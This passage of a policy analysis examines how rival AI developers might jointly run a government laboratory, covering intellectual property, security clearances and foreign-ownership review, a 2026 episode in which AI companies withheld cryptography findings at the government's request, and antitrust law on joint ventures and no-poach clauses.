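Cooling-off periods limit the use of trade secrets that researchers remember. A researcher returning from the laboratory might have to stay off the employer's competing projects for six months, until the knowledge had lost some value. The employer would then lose a top researcher during the loan and for six months after it. Livermore's agreement limits members' hiring of one another's staff but does not restrict what a member's own staff do when they return. California law voids most bans on working for a competitor, so a compulsory wait might be unenforceable there for laboratory employees who resign to join a member.

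Permanent staff with no job waiting at any member company would have less reason to favor one company over another. But over time they would learn every member's methods, which would make them very attractive to hire.

### Who owns what the laboratory produces

The non-disclosure agreement mainly covers what the members bring. Federal law and the government contract largely determine who owns the results. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) explains that universities and nonprofit institutes that run federal laboratories may keep title to inventions made there, within limits and subject to government rights. Laboratories run by for-profit companies once complained that the Department of Energy would not grant them general waivers to do the same. A joint company of AI developers would probably have to negotiate such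 a waiver.

The joint company would normally own an invention made at the laboratory, even if a member's researcher had the idea. If A's employee invented a better training technique there, A would share with B and C any licensing income that the contract let the joint company keep. A would have earned more if the employee had invented the technique at A's own company.

Outside firms can work with a laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory may contribute staff, services and equipment, and may accept money from the firm but not pay it. The parties can agree in advance who will own any inventions, but the government always keeps a free, permanent, nonexclusive license to use them or have someone else use them on its behalf. This would matter to an AI company because the government could hire a competitor to use the company's inventions. In exceptional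 cases, such as a health or safety need, the government can also require the owner to license the inventions to others.

Patents would cover only part of what an AI laboratory makes. Weights and experimental results are data, and patenting a training method would make it public. The Department's model agreement therefore has separate articles for proprietary information that a partner brings and for "protected" information that the joint work produces. The federal statute on these agreements lets a laboratory withhold commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years. That keeps the results from outsiders, but companies that signed one agreement would still have to decide what each of them could see and use. They would also have to specify whether each member received a copy of the weights and whether the government's license covered the weights.

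### The chip makers that shared three national laboratories

Competing companies once jointly directed a large research program at national laboratories, including Livermore. The program worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of about 13 nanometers. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley had been developing the technology with AT&T Bell Labs, using Department of Energy funding. When that funding ended in the mid-1990s, Intel paid to keep the researchers together, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). In 1997 Intel formed EUV LLC with Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, its competitor in processors.

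The consortium promised the laboratories $250 million over three years, which covered all the research costs. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) called this the largest private investment ever in a Department of Energy research project. According to Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), Sandia and Livermore each received 45 percent and Berkeley 10 percent, and other US chip makers could join for at least $5 million. Micron, IBM and the German firm Infineon later joined. The program ran for six years, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* describes it as a $300 million program.

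Because the companies paid for everything, they set the research agenda, and the laboratories worked much like contractors. Mowery, in *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*, contrasts this with earlier agreements in which federal matching funds tempted laboratory staff to oversell their services to industry. One participant told researchers that the three laboratories cooperated unusually well.

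EUV LLC received the rights to all the EUV intellectual property from its program, while the Department kept a royalty-free right to use the technology for defense. The members were also to have two years' exclusive access to the commercial machines. Mowery warned that other chip makers might choose a different technology instead of waiting, which would leave too small a market to repay the machines' developers. The consortium also needed patents from outsiders, including Lucent, which competed with the members in making chips and was backing an alternative to EUV.

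Foreign participation caused the fiercest argument. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon had about 50 and 29 percent of the world market for lithography machines, while American firms together had less than 10 percent. When the consortium began negotiating a license with Nikon, critics objected that a foreign competitor would profit from research that American taxpayers had begun. According to Schacht and McLoughlin, supporters answered that the chip makers were now paying for the research and should be free to choose the best supplier.

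The agreement required a net benefit to the United States, and the government kept the consortium from licensing Japanese suppliers. The government let the Dutch company ASML join in 1999. In return, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from US suppliers, and to share what it learned in a parallel European program. Infineon offered $10 million for access and received it despite the Commerce Department's objections.

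The consortium built a working prototype, but turning it into a product took far longer than planned. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, and devices with chips made by EUV reached the market in 2019. Gwyn and Wurm (2008) argue in *EUV LLC* that American research on the technology would have stopped around 1997 without the consortium. But the consortium did not preserve an American maker of the machines. ASML bought the last one in 2001 and is now the only supplier of EUV machines. According to VerWey, the consortium's former head later blamed the lack of competition on the consortium's failure to see early on that the government would block licenses to Japan.

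Intel and Advanced Micro Devices could share this work because they were future customers for the machine, and Mowery notes that none of the founding members wanted to manufacture it. Each could buy the same equipment and still compete through its own chip designs and production methods, much as SEMATECH's members did when they paid suppliers to improve their tools. Laboratory employees did most of the research, so the companies had little need to reveal their secrets to one another. Intel trained laboratory researchers in its proprietary methods for reducing project risk, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*, but Sandia does not compete with Intel in selling chips.

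AI companies could copy this arrangement for things they all buy, such as faster chips or secure hardware for storing weights. A jointly trained frontier model would be much harder to share this way, because it would compete with every member's products.

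## Classified work, clearances and foreign investors

A company can share its own trade secrets, but neither it nor the joint company can decide to release classified information. An AI laboratory might need classified weapons data to train models, or might produce classified information by finding that a model can do something dangerous. Its staff would then have to keep secrets for the state as well as for their employers.

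### Clearing the company and its people

The government clears organizations and individuals separately. A facility clearance makes an organization eligible for access to classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a joint venture can obtain one only if it is a legal entity, such as a limited liability company, and a government agency or cleared contractor sponsors it. The venture must also be organized and located in the United States, and its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat officer must all hold personal clearances. The agency in charge decides whether a parent organization also needs a facility clearance. If the parent needs one, it must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

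To see classified information, an employee needs a personal clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that the job requires that particular information. The contractor decides who has a need to know. It may request clearances only for the minimum number of people the work requires, so an AI company could not request them for hundreds of researchers in case the laboratory wanted them later.

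The citizenship requirement would exclude many others. Non-citizens can get limited access in rare cases, if they have unusual skills that a project urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, they may not see Top Secret information, intelligence or Restricted Data. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report that draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, says that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Naturalized citizens can hold clearances, although Harris and Harris also worry about Chinese pressure on US citizens with family or financial ties to China.

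Restricted Data covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they use, and the use of that material to produce energy. It is secret by statute from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has released it, whereas most other secrets require an official to decide that the information needs protection. The government has applied this rule to private work too. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer without a clearance, but it dropped the case after others published similar material.

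A temporary Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data. A researcher on a six-month loan could therefore spend much of that time waiting for a final clearance decision. The laboratory could give the researcher unclassified work in the meantime, but would have to keep it separate from its classified work.

### How the government looks for foreign influence

A cleared organization must also pass a test for foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, an organization fails if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power can be indirect, and it counts even if nobody has used it. Officials consider the immediate, intermediate and ultimate parents, so they would examine each member of the joint company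 and then that member's shareholders.

Suppose a foreign fund owns 15 percent of company A, which owns a third of the joint company, so the fund's indirect stake is only 5 percent. But if the fund can appoint a director of A, and A appoints two of the laboratory's six voting governors, officials would have to ask whether the fund could influence A's choice of governors. They would also consider any ownership by a foreign government, the organization's compliance record and the sensitivity of the information.

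An organization that fails the test cannot receive a clearance until it has dealt with the problem. The remedy depends mainly on how much control the foreign owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Possible remedy | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the foreign shareholders and certifies that it can keep them from classified information |
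| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats, and the most sensitive information requires a further approval |
| Effective control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its owner vote the foreign owner's shares |

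DCSA is the Defense Department agency that handles most of these cases. Its *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. A board resolution may be enough in that case.

A special security agreement would be awkward at a nuclear laboratory because officials must find that giving the company access to the most sensitive categories of classified information is consistent with national security. The Department of Energy must also agree before the company can see Restricted Data. A proxy agreement or voting trust avoids these requirements, but the foreign owner gives up its votes, and the company must be able to operate independently of the owner.

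Foreign influence can also come from loans, contracts or sales abroad. Remedies include changing the contracts, reducing foreign income, or separating the part of the company that does classified work. An AI developer might therefore hold its share of the laboratory through a new American subsidiary with its own board. That would help insulate the laboratory from the developer's investors, but it would also mean a weaker performance guarantee.

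### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the test

All three companies would raise questions, though no known fact would clearly disqualify any of them. State-backed funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's investors have included the Japanese group SoftBank, one of its largest shareholders, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Later funding rounds and share sales may have changed these stakes. An investor's right to choose directors, or contractual rights over the company's decisions, would matter most. If no foreign investor has such rights, a board resolution might be enough.

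Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to a photo caption in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), so its shareholders can now change every trading day. OpenAI was also aiming to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A public listing doesn't bar a company from classified work, since BWXT and Amentum are both publicly traded and help run Livermore. But a company must report significant changes in foreign ownership and tell the government when it begins negotiating a merger with a foreign buyer.

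A failure to agree on a remedy could hurt the other members. The government can invalidate an organization's clearance, after which the organization cannot win new classified contracts and can continue existing ones only with the agency's consent. If a foreign investor in company A put the joint company's clearance at risk, B and C might want A to leave, and the members' agreement would need a quick way to arrange its exit.

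Foreign shareholders are less of a problem for Google, because in recent years its two founders have held about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Google would have difficulty with staffing, because its main AI research group, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and British researchers there could not ordinarily work with Restricted Data at a US laboratory. Google would have to send cleared Americans, who might not be the people its partners most wanted.

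Foreign-ownership reviews may soon cover companies that do no classified work. *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a proposed Defense Department rule under which foreign influence could affect whether a company wins, extends or keeps a contract. If the Department adopted the rule and sponsored the AI laboratory, keeping the laboratory's work unclassified would not exempt its operators from review.

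### What a governor may not tell the company

A member's chief executive and directors do not all need clearances. The government can agree to exclude some of them if the board formally records that they will not have classified information and do not need it. The member's cleared governors at the laboratory would then know things that their superiors were not allowed to know.

Suppose a governor from company A learns from a classified test that a certain kind of model is unexpectedly good at designing weapons. The company's board, unaware of the test, is about to spend $5 billion on a model of that kind. The governor is not allowed to tell the board the result. Even advising against the investment without giving a reason could reveal something, so the governor would probably have to stay out of the decision. The company could not tell its shareholders either, because securities rules bar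 classified information from public filings.

AI companies could reduce this problem by appointing governors with no role in their commercial decisions. But these governors would know less about what their companies could offer the laboratory and have less authority to commit staff or computing power to it.

A member whose nominees cannot get clearances loses influence over classified decisions. Suppose companies A, B and C have two governors each, and a majority of those present decides, as at Livermore. If only one of C's governors has a clearance, that governor can still decide the vote when A and B disagree. If neither does, C has no vote, and a chair from A would break a tie between A and B. C could nominate someone else, but its most knowledgeable researchers might be foreign citizens. The government would therefore have some power over who represented C, and it can withdraw a temporary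 clearance with no right of appeal.

### When a member is studying the same question

A classified result at the laboratory would not automatically stop a consortium member from studying the same question. Under the executive order that covers most classified information, the government can classify only what it owns, controls or has someone produce for it. A company that finds the same result with its own staff and money can usually continue, though the government can order secrecy if the company applies for a patent. Restricted Data is riskier, because the government claims authority over it wherever it originates.

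Returning researchers would be a bigger problem for the company than the rule itself. If they had learned at the laboratory that a method worked or failed, they could not tell colleagues who were considering it, even to save them wasted effort. The company might have to keep them off related projects for much longer than the six months that might protect an ordinary trade secret, because information can stay classified for decades.

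The members' use of the laboratory's work would depend largely on the government's classification guide, which lists what staff must treat as secret. A narrow guide might cover weapons data and dangerous test results but leave general training methods unclassified. The members would want such a guide because they could then use those methods in their own businesses. They might still not get the joint model. A model trained on classified files could reproduce parts of them, so the government would probably classify its weights. No member could then sell the model, which would remove one source of rivalry but also one reason to join.

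One company could learn of another's discovery through the laboratory's classified work. If company A reported a discovery to the government, which classified it and asked the laboratory to investigate, researchers on loan from company B might need to know about it for their work. A could not keep them out by itself. Criminal penalties for revealing classified information would protect A more strongly than the members' non-disclosure agreement does, but B's researchers would still know what to look for after returning to B.

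It would also matter whether commercial AI work and weapons research used separate computers and buildings. CSIS notes that nuclear weapons systems at the laboratories run on closed networks, but that much of the supporting research happens in less restricted places. A thief looking for commercial AI secrets there might find information related to nuclear weapons. Officials might also mistake the theft for spying on the weapons program and respond more severely.

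### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 rival AI companies kept an important secret with the government without forming a consortium. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

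Only months earlier, in July, Anthropic had published its methods for a different set of attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had begun private talks with the government by the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress. The NSA asked the companies to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Research was to continue only in tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA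 asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

A company that gives a discovery to the government cannot expect to control who else learns of it. In this case, officials of at least one ally, as well as the companies and the NSA, knew enough about the secret discovery to judge it. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed in December that it was new and valid.

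VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied with the pause, but The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that all three had. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said that Google had nearly stopped in November. If outsiders could not tell who had paused, the companies may not have known either, and each would have worried that a rival was still working. In a joint laboratory, the members could have seen whether the shared project had stopped, but not what their partners were doing in their own laboratories.

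The case is good evidence that competing companies will report a dangerous discovery and withhold its details for months, but much weaker evidence that they could share a laboratory. Each company held its own discovery and dealt with the government, and the joint statement does not describe the companies exchanging methods. Publishing an attack on the internet's cryptography would have earned a company little revenue and brought it blame and perhaps legal trouble, whereas a better training method has commercial value.

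VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". The companies may have cooperated partly to stay on good terms with officials who could delay their products.

Although the methods stayed secret, news of the work got out. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of rumors and apparently conflicting warnings that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that the network's security now depended on trusting the AI companies and "whisper networks" not to hide attacks. People who rely on a public laboratory's tests would have the same complaint if its most important results were classified.

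Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts secrecy about some findings but opposes a slowdown. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and careful disclosure when defenders need time to fix a weakness. But she argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that stopping legitimate research would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have long tested their systems by trying to break them.

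Her argument is strongest if other researchers are close to the same discovery. If they are years behind, a short pause could give banks and governments time to change their systems and leave spies less to steal. The public evidence does not show how far behind they are.

The NSA is considering longer-lasting controls, according to The Block, including clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a right for the agency to see important findings first. Such rules would give the companies cleared staff who could later join a public laboratory. They would also apply the limits on foreign researchers within the companies themselves, even if the companies never formed a consortium.

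## Antitrust law on a joint venture of competitors

AI rivals that formed a joint company to run a government laboratory would be subject to antitrust law. The Clayton Act would apply to the company's creation and the makeup of its board, and the Sherman Act would apply to the members' later agreements. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce both acts. States can also sue, and businesses and individuals bring most of the cases, so one agency's approval would not rule out a lawsuit.

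### Forming the company

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. In a 1964 case about the chemical company Penn-Olin, the Supreme Court held that the section also covers a new company formed by two others.

Parties to large deals must normally notify the agencies and wait 30 days. But Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that the founders of a limited liability company need to notify only if one of them will have a right to at least half the profits or, on dissolution, half the assets. Bechtel has the largest profit share at Livermore, about 42 percent, and three AI companies with equal shares would also fall below the threshold. The agencies can still challenge a deal at any time, even if nobody had to report it. The FTC sued Facebook in 2021 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but it lost at trial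 in November 2025 and has appealed.

To judge a merger, the FTC and DOJ start with an index of market concentration. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the index and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 percent of the market (Cravath, *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ*). The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the thresholds at 2,500 for the index and 200 points for the increase (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

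The table applies these rules to an invented market in which companies A to E have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of sales.

| Event | Index afterward | Change | Merged firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 2,250 | – | – |
| D and E merge | 2,550 | +300 | 25% |
| A, B and C merge | 5,950 | +3,700 | 75% |

Even a merger of the two smallest companies would be presumptively illegal under the thresholds in the 2023 merger guidelines, which are still in effect. JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* reports that the Trump administration's antitrust officials kept the guidelines in 2025 but conceded that they were not perfect and might need revision. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* treated them as current in autumn 2026. The guidelines do not bind courts, and companies can try to rebut the presumption.

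A joint laboratory is not necessarily a merger. If A, B and C kept training and selling their own models, and the laboratory sold nothing commercially, their shares of sales and the index would not change. The Livermore agreement leaves members free to pursue other business, and an AI consortium with the same term would have a good defense against a section 7 challenge. If the companies instead closed their own training programs and all sold the laboratory's model, customers' choice would fall from three models to one.

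In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which they have since withdrawn. The guidelines treated a venture as a merger if it ended all competition between its members in some market and would last more than about ten years. A laboratory contract can run for 20 years, so to avoid being treated as a merger under this test, a consortium would need to show that its members still competed.

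A minority stake can also raise antitrust concerns, because the owner may be able to influence the company without controlling it. The National Law Review traces this concern to Guideline 11. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Google has invested in Anthropic. If a consortium had three members with two votes each, and Google and Anthropic were two of them, an investigator would ask whether Google could influence four of the six votes.

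### One company or three conspirators

Once the company exists, section 1 of the Sherman Act becomes more important. It prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without weighing any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

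A restriction that would be illegal on its own can qualify for the rule of reason if a legitimate venture reasonably needs it. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. For example, two bakers who open a shop together may promise not to open competing shops on the same street, since neither would invest otherwise. Without the joint shop, the same promise would only divide the market.

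These rules apply only if at least two independent parties have agreed on something. A joint company and its owners may count as one party or several, depending on what they are deciding. Two Supreme Court cases show the difference.

From 1998 to 2002, Texaco and Shell refined and sold gasoline in the western United States through a joint venture, Equilon, which set a single price for both brands. Service station owners sued, calling this price fixing. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held 8–0 that the pricing was not illegal per se, because Equilon was a lawful company setting the price of its own products. According to the Federalist Society, the Court accepted that the policy might be "price fixing in a literal sense". Troutman's *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* adds that the Court refused to apply the ancillary-restraints test to a venture's core activity. That test is for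 restrictions on what the owners do outside the venture.

Texaco and Shell had stopped competing with each other in the market where their joint company, Equilon, operated. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* included this fact in the legal question it presented to the Court. AI developers would probably still compete with each other, so *Dagher* would protect their joint company less than it protected Equilon.

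*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) concerned the league's 32 teams, which each owned valuable names and logos and licensed them through a joint company, National Football League Properties. After the teams voted to allow exclusive licenses, the joint company gave Reebok the sole right to make their branded headwear, and American Needle, a hat maker, lost its license. The teams argued that they had acted as a single business. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the teams were separate businesses that could have competed to license their own property, even though they made the decision through a joint company. It sent the case back for judgment under the rule of reason and did not decide whether the exclusive license was illegal.

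An AI laboratory's board would resemble Equilon's when it chose a design for the joint model or set a fee for using the laboratory's computers, but it would resemble the football league if it decided when each member could release its own next model. The case would be harder if the joint company offered the government a package of the members' existing models at one price. The members would own those models separately and could have bid against one another, so a court would probably treat the price as an agreement among competitors.

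How governors vote would also matter. In *American Needle*, the Supreme Court warned that owners may use a joint company to serve their separate interests. The Livermore agreement largely protects governors from liability when they vote as their employers wish. If an AI laboratory's agreement had the same clause, a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the board's decisions were agreements among three rivals.

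### Executives on two boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once if their competing sales exceed certain minimums. Plaintiffs do not have to show that the overlap harmed anyone. The FTC still enforces the rule, and in September 2026 it accepted a proposed order to stop gunmakers from sharing board members, according to Mondaq. The section mentions only corporations, but the FTC applied it to other kinds of company in a 2023 case about two natural gas producers.

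An OpenAI vice president could sit beside a Google vice president on the laboratory's board without breaking section 8 of the Clayton Act, because neither would hold office at the other's company. But if the laboratory sold a model commercially, it would compete with OpenAI, and the OpenAI executive would then be serving two competitors. The member companies could avoid this by keeping the laboratory out of commercial markets or by appointing board members who are not their own directors or officers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would still cover any agreement between the two vice presidents, even an informal one.

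### From safety tests to price talks

The table ranks what members might do together, from least to most risky.

| Conduct | Likely legal test | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's models for dangerous abilities | Rule of reason | Tests that reveal launch plans |
| Sharing the laboratory's computers | Rule of reason | A promise to buy less computing for themselves |
| Training a common model | Rule of reason | Members giving up rival projects |
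| Telling one another future prices or release dates | Rule of reason, with a high chance of trouble | Signs that they then acted on the information together |
| Agreeing on prices, customers or limits on their own products | Usually illegal per se | No connection with the laboratory's work |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Both used models already public, which kept them away from sensitive information but meant the tests came after release. A laboratory that tested unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but the testers would learn what a competitor was about to sell and roughly when. Felstead notes that a company could infer this from access to a model even if nobody mentioned it. The neutral clean team that could protect trade secrets would help here too, since competitors would see only its conclusions.

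Shared computers save money, and the members could use them without discussing products. The antitrust danger would come from a side agreement. If each company had planned to build its own large data center, and all agreed to rely on the laboratory instead, they would have limited their future output.

A shared AI model is harder to judge because the same collaboration could let the members build something none could afford alone or lead them to stop competing with one another. A court would want to know how many strong developers remained outside the venture and whether the members continued their own research. Both sides could cite the economic model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in which the effect of joint decisions on research depends on how much each firm's research benefits its rivals.

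Good motives would not make the last kind of agreement legal. In Felstead's example, two developers agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more safety research. A court could condemn that agreement without considering its purpose. It could do the same with a deal in which one developer sells to businesses, another sells to consumers and each stays out of the other's market. An agreement to hold back a product can also look like a limit on output, which is why proposals for coordinated pauses have caused so much legal argument.

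Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information and keep making their own business decisions. A laboratory could follow this advice more easily for safety testing than for frontier training, because a joint training project involves choosing what the next generation of models will be.

### The promise not to recruit

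Section 16.21 of the Livermore agreement bars the members from recruiting one another's assigned staff for twelve months. AI companies could dispute this clause more than any other in the agreement, because they compete at least as hard for researchers as for customers.

Companies that agree not to hire from each other are restraining trade in labor. In 2010 the Department of Justice sued six technology companies, including Apple, Google and Intel, over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. Some of the companies worked together on products, but the promises also covered employees who had no part in that work, and the Department called the promises illegal per se. The companies settled with the Department, and in 2015 four of them agreed to pay $415 million to settle a separate suit by workers.

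Livermore's clause is easier to defend because it covers the people a member assigns to the joint work and ends after a fixed time. A federal appeals court accepted a comparable argument in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). AMN, which supplied traveling nurses to hospitals, passed some assignments to Aya, a competitor, on condition that Aya not recruit AMN's staff. The court found that AMN reasonably needed this protection to work with a rival, so it applied the rule of reason, and Aya lost. The court covers California, where many AI companies are based.

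AI companies would need the no-recruitment clause more than the companies at Livermore do, because without it they would have one more reason to hold back their best researchers. The clause would also do more harm, since the two companies that had just seen how good those researchers were could not recruit them. An engineer whom BWXT may not recruit can work for dozens of other contractors, but a specialist in frontier training has perhaps half a dozen possible employers who could make full use of those skills.

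A no-poaching clause between the members would probably survive if it covered only researchers who had worked at the laboratory, let them apply for jobs on their own initiative and expired within a year. A court could strike it down if the members extended it to all their employees or kept renewing it. Judges would also ask whether the members could have achieved the same thing with less harm, such as by paying researchers a bonus for returning to their own companies. California law is a further obstacle. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a state appeals court refused to enforce a no-hire promise between two businesses, partly because it covered employees who had never worked on their contract.

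If 40 researchers each showed that the clause had cost them $1 million in pay, their losses would total $40 million. Successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses, so the companies would owe $120 million, well over twice the yearly fee at Livermore.

### What a research venture gains by notifying the government

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 could limit such damages to the $40 million if a court saw the no-hire clause as part of carrying out the venture. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because American companies said that fear of antitrust suits kept them from doing research together.

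The act covers most of what an AI laboratory would do. It lists theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of prototypes, the production of a product or service, and the exchange of research information, and it lets a venture build and run its own facilities. It protects such a venture in three ways:

- Courts must use the rule of reason. They must consider competition in research and development as well as in products, and take worldwide capacity into account where appropriate, so a consortium could point to Chinese developers as competitors.
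- Plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, plus interest and costs, if the venture has notified the government.
- A venture that wins a damages case may be able to recover its lawyers' fees.

To limit the damages they could owe in an antitrust suit, the members must notify the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. They must name the parties and describe the venture's purpose, and the government then publishes a notice. The limit applies only to conduct within that description. Members that reported a safety-testing venture and then trained a frontier model would need to notify the agencies again for the limit to cover the training.

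The act does not approve a venture or prevent anyone from suing it. Felstead stresses that its definition of a joint venture leaves out several kinds of conduct:

- Members may not exchange information about costs, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need.
- They may not restrict the marketing or supply of products, apart from certain dealings in what the venture itself makes.
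- They may not divide a market between them.
- They may not restrict one another's outside research, unless this is reasonably needed to stop the misuse of secrets contributed to the venture.

The exclusion for outside research would matter a great deal to AI companies because each might want the others to promise not to use the joint laboratory's findings in a competing model. A narrow promise about one member's secrets could qualify, but a general promise not to train competing models would not.

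A venture that produces something must also have its main production facilities in the United States, and the companies that control its members must be American or come from a country that treats American firms fairly under its antitrust law. A laboratory on US government land would meet the first requirement, but it might have to answer questions about the second if a member had a controlling owner abroad.

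The act suits a joint company better than it suits looser cooperation. Its rule-of-reason protection applies to people "making or performing a contract" for a joint venture, and Felstead points out that informal collaboration may fall outside it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* likewise argues that notification rarely helps researchers who need to call a counterpart at another company the same day. Members of a laboratory company would have a contract from the start and months to file a notification, so they could lawfully do more together inside the company than they could confidently do through informal contact.

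### The missing guidelines

For 24 years, companies planning a joint venture could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would judge it. The guidelines also described "safety zones". According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if it and its members together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market.

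The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. They offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

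The FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026, and requested comments by April 24. They asked which topics and technologies needed guidance, such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations, according to the FTC's announcement. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, after AI companies had asked for antitrust relief, a senior Justice Department official said the department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

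A consortium of the leading developers may have lost less than this history suggests, since companies with 75 percent of a market could never have used the 20 percent zone. The inquiry received a proposal for a 25 percent threshold for joint research, according to aicentral, but that would also be too low for them. The old guidelines had a second zone for research, which applied if at least three independent efforts with the necessary assets remained outside the collaboration. A joint laboratory of two or three developers might have qualified if officials counted the companies left out as true equals. That zone would be the most useful part of the guidelines for the agencies to restore.

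### Does uncertainty keep AI companies apart?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) believes that most joint safety work would survive a court challenge but that fear of one still deters companies. He suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. He wants new guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research, and either an amended research-venture act or a new exemption.

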